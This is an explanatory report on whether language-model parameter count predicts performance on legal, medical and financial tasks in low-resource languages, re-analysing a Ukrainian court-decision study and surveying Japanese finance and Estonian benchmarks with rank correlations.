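# Does parameter count predict how well a language model does specialist work in a low-resource language?

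## Parameters, low-resource languages and specialist tasks

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little so that the predictions fit the training text better. A straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters, a and b, while a current language model usually has billions. Developers often put the count in the product name (Llama 3.3 70B has 70 billion), and people choosing a model tend to treat it as a measure of quality. It is much less clear whether the count predicts how well a model does legal, medical or financial work in a language with little training text.

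A model's parameter count determines how much memory it needs. Many models store each parameter in two bytes. On that basis, *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives memory requirements of 54 to 72 gigabytes for open models of 27 billion parameters and up, and 2.3 to 3.3 gigabytes for models of one to two billion, which fit on a laptop's graphics chip. If a hospital is not allowed to send patient data to an outside service, this difference can determine which model it chooses before it considers accuracy.

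### Total and active parameters

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token, whereas a mixture-of-experts model skips most of them. Many of its layers contain a large set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The router learns how to make these selections during training. Despite the name, an expert doesn't normally specialize in a subject such as law or medicine.

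NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 512 experts in each such layer, of which the router picks 22 per token. The model has about 120 billion parameters in total and about 12 billion active ones, meaning the parameters that process any one token. The two counts are even further apart in Mistral Large 3, for which Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) gives 675 billion total and 41 billion active. (The developer's documentation page, *Mistral Large 3* (2025), marks the model as deprecated from 31 October 2026 in favour of Mistral Large 4.)

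Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, while active parameters largely determine the computation per token. The two counts can rank models in opposite orders, so calling one model "larger" is ambiguous unless the count is specified. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (Ovcharov, 2026) lists Llama 3.3 70B as dense, which means all 70 billion of its parameters are active. Mistral Large 3 is almost ten times larger by total count but considerably smaller by active count.

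Some evidence favors using total rather than active parameters when the task depends on knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) reasons that if each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, the minimum number of parameters a model needs grows in proportion to the number of separate facts it stores. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 201 models on most of them. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in knowledge and active parameters for 41%. Published sizes also usually give the total, and "size" without a qualifier means total parameters.

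### How size came to stand for quality

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) trace the assumption that bigger models are better to AlexNet, an image-recognition model whose developers wrote that faster chips and bigger datasets alone would improve their results. Richard Sutton generalised the point in his essay on the "bitter lesson", arguing that methods that use more computation perform better in the long run. Benchmarks then favoured scale, reviewers asked for it, and regulators in the US and the EU wrote rules that assumed larger models are more powerful.

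The assumption worked well for some years. Frontier models grew from 117 million parameters (GPT-1) to 175 billion (GPT-3) and an estimated 1.8 trillion (GPT-4), according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). Each was clearly better than the last. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to its size and the amount of text it was trained on, gave theoretical support for the pattern.

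GPT-4o then broke the trend. Erdil estimates that it has around 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, but it did better on benchmarks. Developers had learned to train smaller models on more text and on the output of larger models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, still uses parameter count as shorthand for capability, treating the trillion mark as a sign of how far Chinese developers have caught up with their US rivals.

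Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, calls size "a primary reference point for interpreting capabilities and costs" and infers it from how much famous text a model can recite. Erdil estimates size from price and speed, and acknowledges that the GPT-4o figure could be off by a factor of two. Buyers therefore can't use parameter count to judge many of the strongest models on sale, and research on whether size predicts performance relies heavily on models with published weights.

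### What makes a language low-resource

In this report, a low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many speakers it has. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found that the most common criterion was the amount of data available. Others included the number of native speakers, a lack of basic software, and the language's standing in schools and government. Some of the languages in those papers, such as Quechua, have millions of speakers.

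Whether Swedish counts as a low-resource language depends on how the term is defined. Swedish has about 10 million speakers, state support and a large literature, yet Molavi and colleagues note that its training-data share (the fraction of a model's training text in a given language) is 0.15% for Llama 2, against 89.7% for English. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) lists other small shares for Llama 2, including German at 0.17%, French at 0.16%, Chinese at 0.13% and Ukrainian at 0.07%. By these shares alone, every language except English would count as low-resource. But a small share can still be a lot of text. Swedish made up 0.7% of the training data for PaLM, an older Google model, and that came to 5.2 billion tokens.

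Llama 2 appears often in such comparisons because few developers publish the language breakdown of their training data. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated this breakdown for other open models by having each generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting how many were in each language. For every model, the share of English was far higher than on the web.

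Resources make more sense as a scale. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) found that researchers had called 1,073 languages "low-resource", some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translations available for each. Nearly three quarters scored below 10. Speaker numbers were only a rough guide to a language's score. Basque and Welsh score far above what their populations would suggest, while Malay, with about 250 million speakers on a broad count, scores 24, largely because researchers file the relevant data under Indonesian.

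### Tasks, tokens and ways of asking

A specialist task requires the knowledge or the wording of a field such as law, medicine or finance. Examples include answering a Swedish medical exam question and listing every statute article that a Ukrainian court decision cites. Small errors matter more in these tasks than in ordinary conversation, since changing one term, negation or dose can reverse the meaning of a medical question.

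Before a model can process any of this, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. It holds a fixed vocabulary of pieces, and a word outside that vocabulary comes out as several. The average number of tokens per word is the tokenizer's fertility:

F = tokens / words

Ovcharov measured a fertility (tokens per word) of about 2.43 for Llama 4 and 3.90 for Qwen3 on Ukrainian court decisions. A 1,000-word decision therefore becomes about 2,434 tokens with Llama 4 and 3,902 with Qwen3, and commercial providers generally charge by the token.

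Results also depend on how a tester puts the question. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Classify this decision as civil, criminal, commercial or administrative", and the text of the decision. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples; Ovcharov used three. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When Molavi and colleagues turned this mode on in six models, the average loss from asking in Swedish instead of English fell from 6.2 percentage points to 1.7, although the models' parameters had not changed.

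An adapted model has had further training on a particular language, field or task. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes Jupiter-N, a version of Nemotron 3 Super trained further on a mixture that includes Welsh conversations, Welsh legislation and the proceedings of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Such training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, so comparing parameter counts can't show whether a model has been adapted.

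Two more terms are needed to compare models fairly. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a design, a tokenizer and a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Mistral AI's dense models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters are one example. Contamination means that a model's training data included test items or close variants of them, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

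### Three meanings of "predict"

People who say that size predicts performance can mean at least three things: that larger models do better on average, that the larger of two particular models will do better, or that a model's score can be forecast from its size. Most of the evidence they cite supports only the first claim. But someone choosing between two products needs the second, and someone deciding whether a model will be good enough for a clinic needs the third.

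Six invented models are enough to show the gap:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 58 |
| B | 8 | 74 |
| C | 30 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 70 |
| E | 120 | 81 |
| F | 400 | 67 |

The three larger models average 72.7%, and the three smaller ones 62.3%. But the larger model scores lower in six of the 15 possible pairs, so choosing the larger of two models would pick the better one 60% of the time, not much more often than choosing at random. Model F, the largest, scores lower than Model B, which is a fiftieth of its size.

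Parameter count is even worse at forecasting individual scores. The best-fitting line through these points rises a little under five points for every tenfold increase in size, and it misses model C by 12 points and model E by 11. Both errors are larger than the gap between the two averages.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. Larger models usually score higher on *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests. But a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters beats the average of the size class above it, and Hermes 4 70B and IBM's Granite 4.0 consistently do worse than the size class below theirs.

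### Correlation, and why a handful of models says little

A correlation squeezes a table like this into one number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two quantities rise together perfectly; at 0 there is no such tendency; at −1, one falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho) ignores the distances and compares only the two orderings. With n models, no ties, and d the difference between a model's rank by size and its rank by score,

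ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For the six invented models, the squared rank differences add up to 24, and ρ is 0.31. Pearson's correlation is 0.17 on the raw sizes and 0.36 on their logarithms, which treat each doubling as an equal step. The raw figure is lower because model F is so much larger than the others that it strongly affects the fitted line. Model sizes range from under one billion to over a trillion parameters, so rank correlation is usually the safer summary.

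A rank correlation of 0.31 from six models deserves very little trust. If the six scores are shuffled at random, more than a quarter of the shuffles give a correlation at least that high. The usual approximation puts the 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, at about −0.67 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be strong, absent or reversed. The interval's width depends mainly on how many items are compared. Massoud and Ahmadi's correlations, for example, have margins of 0.05 to 0.07 either way with some 800 languages and 0.10 to 0.19 with 112.

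Tests of language models rarely include close to 112 models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, is one of the larger ones, with 39 models in three size classes. Total parameter count and summary quality had a rank correlation of 0.45. If the calculation included all 39 models, the confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.67, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. Two of the top three models have 20 billion parameters or fewer. *MÖVE* does not formally test for differences between the size classes because the medium group had only nine models and the large group eight.

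Ovcharov concludes that "model scale is a poor proxy for domain performance" from tests of seven models, and Amazon has not disclosed the size of one of them. With only six models of known size, a rank correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.8 for its confidence interval to exclude zero.

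## Seven models on Ukrainian court decisions

Ovcharov ran the tests in April and May 2026 for LEX AI, a legal-technology platform in Kyiv. The models tested have 32 to 675 billion parameters. The paper includes enough of its numbers to check the main conclusion, and those numbers support much less than Ovcharov claims.

### How the study worked

Ovcharov drew 300 documents from Ukraine's public register of court decisions, 75 each from civil, criminal, commercial and administrative cases, and sent them to seven models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several developers. Each model did three tasks.

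The easiest task was to name the type of case. Court clerks enter this in the register, so the correct answers are reliable.

The second task was to name the outcome: granted, denied, partially granted, left without consideration, or closed. Ovcharov had to construct the correct answers. A pattern-matching program looked for set phrases in the ruling at the end of each decision, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was not one of the seven, classified the same passage. Their labels matched for 205 decisions. Nemotron 3 Super supplied a third label for the other 95, which settled 68 of them. Ovcharov discarded the remaining 27, so all the scores below refer to 273 decisions.

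For the third task, the model had to list every statute article that the decision cites. Ovcharov compared its list with a reference list from another pattern-matching program and calculated an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's articles that are on the reference list, and R is the share of the reference list that the model found. F1 is 1 when the two lists match exactly.

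Every model did each task zero-shot and then again with three worked examples. Reasoning mode was off throughout. These are the zero-shot results:

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Case type (%) | Outcome (%) | Extraction (F1) | Three-task score | Classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 / 12 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 0.543 | 83.1 | 97.5 |
| Nova Pro | undisclosed | 98.2 | 92.3 | 0.575 | 82.7 | 95.2 |
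| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 / 70 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 0.604 | 81.6 | 92.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 / 41 | 95.6 | 91.6 | 0.561 | 81.1 | 93.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 / 17 | 98.9 | 91.2 | 0.487 | 79.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 / 22 | 97.4 | 93.8 | 0.463 | 79.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 / 32 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 0.514 | 77.8 | 91.0 |

The three-task score is the average of the two accuracies and the F1 score multiplied by 100. The classification score leaves extraction out.

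Nemotron ranked first on both scores. Mistral Large 3 has 5.6 times as many parameters, but it cost three times as much to run and scored two points lower on the three tasks combined. Ovcharov advises practitioners to "ignore parameter counts".

### Recalculating the correlation

Nemotron and Mistral are one pair of models, and the claim is about size in general. Rank correlation is a better test because it uses all six models of known size:

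| Model | Rank by total parameters | Rank by active parameters | Rank by three-task score | Rank by classification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

For total parameters and the three-task score, the differences between the ranks are −2, −2, −2, 3, 3 and 0. Their squares add up to 30, so

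ρ = 1 − (6 × 30) / (6 × 35) = 0.14

The squared rank differences for the classification score add up to 20, which gives a correlation of 0.43. For active parameters, the sum is 38 with the three-task score and 62 with the classification score, which gives correlations of −0.09 and −0.77.

The answer depends on the choice of parameter count and score. Models with more total parameters did slightly or moderately better, while those with more active parameters did no better or much worse. Removing Nemotron alone raises the two correlations for total parameters from 0.14 to 0.40 and from 0.43 to 0.60.

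None of the four correlations is statistically significant. Six models can be ranked in 720 ways. If size were unrelated to performance, each ranking would be equally likely, and 24 of them (3.3%) would give a correlation of 0.89 or more in either direction. The next possible value, 0.83 or more, would occur in 5.8%, so the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 0.89, somewhat stricter than the approximate 0.8. Even the −0.77 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

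The data neither show an effect of size nor exclude one. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.76 to 0.86, which includes the 0.45 reported for German summaries in the MÖVE benchmark and considerably stronger correlations.

The table shows that the larger of two models isn't always the better one. The model with more total parameters wins 9 of the 15 possible pairs on the three-task score and 9 on the classification score, so choosing by total parameter count alone would have been slightly better than choosing at random.

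Ovcharov suggests that the share of Ukrainian in the training data, the tokenizer and the ability to follow non-English instructions matter more than size. The study can test only the tokenizer. If efficient tokenizers made models more accurate, fertility and accuracy would have a strong negative correlation. Across the seven models, the rank correlation of fertility is 0.04 with the classification score and −0.36 with the three-task score. With only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant. The two Qwen3 models have nearly the same fertility, the worst of the seven, yet one comes second on classification and the other last.

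### What the outcome scores measure

Of the 273 decisions, 230 have the outcome "granted", so a program that always gave this answer would score 84.2%. Qwen3 32B scored 86.8%, which is only seven more correct decisions. The set of possible outcomes is also odd, because a quarter of the sampled decisions came from criminal cases but "guilty" was not an option. "Partially granted" was an option, but Claude disputed all ten decisions with that label, and none of them remained after validation.

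With so many decisions in one class, accuracy mostly measures how well a model recognises "granted". The paper also gives accuracy for each outcome separately, and averaging the four remaining outcomes with equal weight reorders the models. Mistral Large 3 comes first with 92.7%. Nemotron comes last with 85.3%, mainly because it missed three of the seven "closed" cases. Each of those seven counts for 3.6 points of the average, so this ranking isn't secure either. Still, the choice of measure matters a great deal, since on the outcome task alone the rank correlation with active parameters is −0.60 under plain accuracy and 0.66 under the equal-weight average.

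Nemotron's role in making the labels is a more serious problem. When the pattern-matching program and Claude disagreed, a label survived only if Nemotron sided with one of them. The "correct" answer on all 68 disputed decisions is therefore the one Nemotron had already given as a judge. Working back from the published percentages gives the number of outcomes each model got right:

| Model | Undisputed decisions (of 205) | Disputed decisions (of 68) |
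|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 201 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 201 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 200 | 56 |
| Nova Pro | 199 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 198 | 47 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 197 | 53 |
| Qwen3 32B | 194 | 43 |

On the undisputed decisions, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick tie at 98.0%, and only seven decisions separate the best model from the worst. Nemotron's entire lead over Maverick comes from the disputed decisions, as do eight of the 12 decisions by which it beats Mistral.

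Ovcharov reports the tie and argues that Nemotron's overall lead doesn't depend on the disputed cases, since it is in joint first place without them. That is true of first place, but the margin does depend on them. Nemotron may simply be better at hard cases. An independent third judge would have settled the question, as Ovcharov acknowledges. (LEX AI belongs to NVIDIA's Inception programme for start-ups. Ovcharov discloses this and states that NVIDIA did not fund the work.)

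The significance tests don't settle the question either. Ovcharov compared outcome accuracies with McNemar's test, which uses only the decisions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The test gives p = 0.02 for Nemotron against Mistral, but this is one of several comparisons with Nemotron, and it would probably not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The test also assumes that the disputed labels are correct.

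### When the ruling is hidden

The models received the full text of each decision, including the ruling. When Ovcharov later offered a Ukrainian dataset to LEXTREME, a collection of legal tests, the proposal included only the facts of each case, because the ruling "contains the answer directly" (*Add Ukrainian court decisions judgment prediction subset*). The outcome task in the seven-model study is thus closer to finding and reading a sentence than to legal reasoning. It is still useful for labelling cases in a legal database, but it is so easy that a better model has little room to score higher than the others.

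Models with similar scores can score very differently once the answer is hidden. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave nine models Dutch court documents and asked whether each was a judgment or an advisory opinion. The best and worst models were 0.6 points apart. When Ovcharov blanked out the words that name the document type, the gap grew to 47.6 points.

*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), a larger Ukrainian follow-up, tested whether the same seven models could predict the outcomes of 800 cases from the facts alone. There were six possible outcomes, this time including "guilty", and about 61% of the cases were "granted". The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the individual outcomes so that rare outcomes count as much as common ones.

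Nemotron had the highest accuracy of the seven models, 62.3%, but the lowest macro-F1, 22.7%. It correctly classified 97% of the "granted" cases and none of the "guilty" ones, so its results were close to those of a program that always answers "granted". Llama 3.3 70B had the best zero-shot macro-F1 at 40.6%, followed by Nova Pro at 39.4% and Mistral Large 3 at 35.4%.

Over the six models of known size, macro-F1 has a rank correlation of 0.26 with total parameters and 0.83 with active parameters. The correlation with active parameters has the opposite sign to the −0.77 in the original study, which used the same models, language and register. It is also below the 0.89 needed for significance at the 5% level with six models, and it drops to 0.49 when the prompt includes three worked examples. The labels are rough too, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with 70% of the 50 it checked. These results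 don't establish that active parameters determine performance on Ukrainian law, but the −0.77 is no more reliable.

The case-type ranking didn't replicate either. On 2,000 decisions, all seven models scored between 96.4% and 97.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, which tied for first in the original study, came last. Llama 3.3 70B had been last in the original study, significantly behind Maverick by McNemar's test. It now scored 0.9 percentage points higher than Maverick.

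Something similar happened with Czech judgments. The first release of *Multi-Legal-Bench* reported that Nemotron was well ahead of the other models at classifying them. Ovcharov later found that the scoring program marked answers wrong if they contained Czech accents, which five of the seven models had correctly used. With the error fixed, Llama 3.3 70B scored 93.1% and Nemotron 77.2%, and Ovcharov retracted the claim.

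### The extraction task and the claim about "all tasks"

Ovcharov writes that Nemotron beat Mistral Large 3 on all three tasks, and repeats the claim in the advice to practitioners. But in the results table, Mistral scores higher on extraction, with 0.561 to Nemotron's 0.543.

With worked examples in the prompt, the 675-billion-parameter Mistral scores higher than the 120-billion-parameter model on all three tasks: 94.9% to 94.5% on case type, 85.3% to 83.2% on outcomes and 0.560 to 0.547 on extraction. Some of these margins are tiny. Still, the paper's best-known result, that the smaller model beats the larger one, holds only when the prompt contains no examples.

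The extraction scores also have a problem. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list the citations in 30 decisions and compared the result with the reference lists. About 91% of the articles on the reference lists were real citations, but the lists contained only 55% of the citations Claude found.

Suppose a decision cites 20 articles. The reference list would contain about 12 entries, 11 of them correct. A model that found all 20 citations and nothing else would match 11 entries, so its precision would be 11/20, its recall 11/12, and its F1 0.69. A model that listed only the 11 prominent citations on the reference list would have an F1 of 0.96.

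Ovcharov argues that the gap in the reference list affects all models equally and so preserves their ranking. That would be true if every model found the same mix of prominent and obscure citations. If some models are more thorough than others, the scoring penalizes the thorough ones. Qwen3 235B came last on this task with 0.463, but the score doesn't show whether it missed many citations or found many that the reference list lacked.

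This affects the correlations because extraction accounts for most of the difference between the two overall scores. On extraction alone, the rank correlation with total parameters is −0.14. Ovcharov repeated the task on 1,794 decisions, with stricter matching that required the right law as well as the right article. In that run, Qwen3 235B moved from last place to third and the correlation rose to 0.54.

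### Two Qwen3 models, with and without examples

The two Qwen3 models give the study's closest comparison to a fair test of size, because they come from one developer and share a tokenizer. The comparison is imperfect because the 235B is a mixture-of-experts model with 22 billion active parameters, so it has more parameters in total than the dense 32B but fewer active ones.

Zero-shot, the 235B model scores higher than the 32B model on outcomes (93.8% to 86.8%) and case type (97.4% to 95.2%), but lower on extraction. With three worked examples, its outcome score falls to 67.8%, while the 32B model's rises to 89.7%. Changing only the prompt turns the larger model's 7-point lead on outcomes into a 22-point deficit.

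Ovcharov tried to find out why. The three examples had come from the rarer outcomes, which might have misled the models about how common each outcome was. So Ovcharov tried five examples in roughly natural proportions, four "granted" and one "denied". The 235B model scored 67.4%, no better than before. Ovcharov also varied the wording of the instructions, but accuracy never exceeded 60.1%. Ovcharov concluded that Ukrainian examples interfere with the models, because Ukrainian words take so many endings that a few examples draw the models' attention to the wrong forms.

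One of the wording test's three conditions, the original Ukrainian prompt with worked examples, seems to be the same condition that produced 67.8% in the main results, but here the score is 49.1%. The model, the task and the number of decisions are the same, and the paper doesn't explain the difference of about 51 decisions. Ovcharov set the models to pick the most likely token every time, so random variation in the output shouldn't account for it. If one condition can produce two scores 19 points apart, a gap of 22 points between two models is weak evidence about the effect of their size.

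Later tests also count against the idea that Ukrainian examples are inherently harmful. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) covers 12 models on two tasks, sorting news by topic and classifying court outcomes. The texts in both tasks are Ukrainian, with the same word endings. With examples, Qwen3 32B improved from 57.8% to 72.5% on the news and from 38.8% to 40.3% on the court cases. Qwen3 8B gained 37 points on the news and almost 10 on the court cases. Qwen3 14B gained 35 points on the news but lost half a point on the court cases.

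In *UA-Legal-Bench*, the 235B model's collapse didn't recur. Adding examples lowered its score by 0.4 points on hidden outcomes and raised it by 14.8 points on identifying the form of a judgment. The 235B model beats the smaller Qwen3 model, the 32B, on all five tasks, both with and without examples, by 0.2 to 14.6 points. Ovcharov nevertheless cites this pair as evidence that larger models aren't reliably better, writing that the 235B model "scores lower" on hidden outcomes, but its score of 34.7% is higher than the 32B's 31.4%.

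### A word-count classifier and three periods

The original study ends with a comparison in which size seems even less important. Ovcharov divided Ukrainian decisions into three periods: before the war (2008–2013), from the annexation of Crimea until the full-scale invasion (2014–2021), and since the invasion (2022–2026). For each period, Ovcharov trained a simple classifier that counts the words in a decision, gives more weight to distinctive ones, and learns which words go with which outcome. Nemotron and Qwen3 235B also classified decisions from each period zero-shot.

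| Accuracy (%) | 2008–2013 | 2014–2021 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 86.5 | 83.7 | 69.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 90.5 | 82.7 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 88.1 | 86.3 | 66.1 |

The word counter beats both language models on the most recent decisions. Ovcharov concludes that neither scale nor zero-shot prompting can overcome the difficulty of recent cases.

The three rows don't come from the same test, though. The classifier was trained on 5,000 labelled decisions per period and tested on 1,000 more from the same period. The language models were given no examples and were tested on 168 decisions per period, with equal numbers of each outcome. Their decisions came from the released dataset, which has 14,452. The classifier would have needed 18,000 in all, so at least some of its decisions must have come from elsewhere. Ovcharov was rebuilding the dataset at the time. In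 the LEXTREME discussion, its stated size goes from 10,268 decisions to 150,000 and then to 428,075, and the LEXTREME maintainer asks for an explanation of the discrepancies.

With only 168 decisions, each language model's score has a margin of error of about seven points either way. Qwen3 235B's deficit of 3.2 points is well within that margin. Nemotron's deficit of 8.0 points is borderline significant, even before allowing for the different test sets.

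The fall over time may be real, since all three rows show it, but the cause is unclear. Martial law changed court procedure and brought new kinds of cases. The documents also became much longer, with the median statement of facts in the full dataset growing from 4,607 characters before the war to 13,790 after the invasion.

In a follow-up, *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) trained versions of XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that classifies text but doesn't write it, on 342,460 decisions from the three periods. The paper again makes a mismatched comparison, because it compares these models' macro-F1 scores with the word counter's accuracies from the earlier study, which are a different measure on different documents.

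The follow-up contains one properly matched comparison of size, between the 278-million-parameter and 560-million-parameter versions of XLM-RoBERTa, which Ovcharov trained and tested on the same decisions. When the training and test decisions came from the same period, the larger version averaged 64.7% and the smaller one 63.4%. When Ovcharov trained them on pre-war decisions and tested them on decisions made since the invasion, the larger version lost 27.2 points and the smaller one 20.3, so the larger version scored lower.

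## Exams and native-language benchmarks across many models

Seven models tested on one set of court decisions were too few to show whether size matters. Other benchmarks test a dozen or more models from different developers on the same questions, so a correlation with size is more informative. In most of them, larger models with published weights score higher on average. This correlation is strongest on factual exams and much weaker on questions that are hard because of the language itself.

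None of these benchmarks tests exactly what a hospital or law firm in a small language community needs to know. The Japanese finance exams test specialist work, but Japanese has plenty of training text. The Estonian and African benchmarks cover languages with much less text, but mostly test general skills. One medical benchmark includes Swahili and Zulu, but the developers of its best models don't disclose the models' sizes.

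### Factual exams

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. Nine of the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. Each model answered every question three times, and each exam counts equally towards the overall score. In the main test the models had no tools, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

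Across the nine open-weight models, total parameter count and score had a Pearson correlation of 0.82. This is the strongest published correlation for specialist work covered here, but with only nine models, the standard 95% interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.96.

| Model | Total parameters | Released (2026) | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | October | 83.4 | 92.9 |
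| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | July | 79.9 | 91.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | about half a trillion | October | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | under a trillion | August | 62.5 | 85.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | about a trillion | September | 62.1 | 86.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | about a trillion | April | 59.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about a trillion | October | 58.2 | 75.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | under a trillion | August | 57.7 | 87.6 |
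| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | under a trillion | September | 50.9 | 75.8 |

The correlation depends heavily on the two Kimi K3 models, which are much larger than the rest and score highest. Their results aren't independent of each other, because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Without these two models, the pattern disappears. The three models with about a trillion parameters average 59.8%, and the four smaller "Flash" models average 61.1%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has about half as many parameters as the trillion-parameter models but beats all three by at least 11 points.

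Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as Kimi K3 but scored 3.5 points higher. Sugiura and colleagues attribute the difference to post-training, the later stage of training when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The gap is modest compared with the variation between runs, since K3's three scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Contamination could also have raised some scores. The exams took place between May and August, and none of the nine open-weight models has a published training cutoff date. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the two exceptions to the size pattern, both came out in October, so their developers could have trained them on the exam questions. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and Mistral Large 4 also came out in October but scored poorly.

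Missing knowledge was the most common reason for wrong answers. Models often described the purpose of a legal provision correctly but couldn't list its requirements. This fits Li's finding that the number of obscure facts a model can recall rises with its total parameters. It also suggests that size should matter less when a model can look things up, and the second test supports this. With a terminal and web access, the gap between the best and worst open-weight models shrank from 32.5 points to 18.2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowly overtook Kimi K3, which has more than five times as many parameters. The Flash models averaged 85.2% and the trillion-parameter models 78.7%.

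Japanese is not a low-resource language, but the exams are still relevant because national tax and accounting rules make up a small part of any model's training data. General ability didn't make up for this. Kimi K3.1 Pro reportedly beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, by 65.7% to 58.2%, but it scored 10.2 points lower on the finance exams without tools. In a low-resource language, the relevant rules would appear even less often in the training data. JFinBench can't show whether a larger model would then have a bigger advantage or whether there would be too little text for any model to learn from.

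### Estonian facts and Estonian grammar

Estonian has about a million native speakers. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark*, Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) built seven tests from material written in Estonian, with no translated questions. The tests include 1,614 questions from national school exams, 800 from an Estonian trivia board game, and 1,400 exercises in putting an adjective and noun into the right grammatical case. Lillepalu and Alumäe tested 26 instruction-tuned models, which are post-trained to act as assistants, 19 of them open-weight. They also tested six base models, which haven't had this training.

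Lillepalu and Alumäe report a clear positive relationship between total size and average score, without giving a coefficient. Ranking the 19 open-weight models by size and by their published scores gives these results:

| Test | Rank correlation with total parameters | Pairs in which the larger model scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| School exams | 0.94 | 152 of 167 |
| Estonian trivia | 0.68 | 130 of 167 |
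| Grammatical cases | 0.56 | 121 of 167 |
| Average of six tests | 0.70 | 131 of 167 |

(The average leaves out the seventh test, which asked models to identify the speakers in radio transcripts, because some models failed it completely.)

The correlation of 0.70 for the average has a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.88, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Parameter count is also useful for choosing between two models. The larger model was the better one 91% of the time on school exams and 78% of the time on the average, compared with 60% in the Ukrainian study.

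School exams test subjects such as physics, biology and history, most of which a model can learn from text in any language. A large model can read the question in Estonian and draw on facts it learned in English. The trivia questions are mostly about Estonia, and the case exercises require knowing how Estonian words change their endings. The amount of Estonian in the training data probably matters more for both, and the correlation with size is weaker.

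The biggest exception supports this explanation. The EstLLM project trained Llama 3.1 8B further on Estonian data. The resulting model averages 45.4, compared with 24.4 for the standard assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. It beats every other model of up to 12 billion parameters and all but one of the medium-sized models (27 to 120 billion).

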